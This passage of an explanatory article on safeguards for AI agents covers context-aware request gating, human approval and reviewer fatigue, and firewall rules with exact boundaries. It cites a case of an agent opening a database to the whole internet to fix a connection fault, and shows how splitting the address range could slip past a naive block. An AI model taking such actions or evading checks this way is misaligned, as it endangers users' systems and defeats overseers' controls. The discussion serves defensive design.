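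**More context can help the gate.** A message can look harmless until it is read alongside the same person's earlier messages. OpenAI has a model write short summaries of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. Anthropic considers some account information and gives verified life-science organisations access with looser restrictions. The decision then rests partly on who is asking, which is easier to judge than the text. This can't help with a new user, and a verified researcher may still ask for something dangerous.

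**Asking a person** avoids having to define the boundary in advance, and CUGA asks for human approval of high-risk actions. He and Yu object that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly. Human approval is therefore more useful if another rule has already reduced the number of requests.

**Control actions that have exact boundaries.** In one case that He and Yu describe, an agent tries to fix a connection fault by opening a database to the entire internet. In the firewall's notation, this is the address range 0.0.0.0/0, and a program can block it without analyzing the agent's reasons. But blocking only that range isn't enough, because an agent could get the same effect by opening both 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1, which each cover half of all addresses in this format. A better rule would limit the total number of addresses that can reach the database,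 for example to 256. A solver could then prove that no sequence of permitted changes exceeds the limit. The rule can't determine whether an attacker's address is among those 256.
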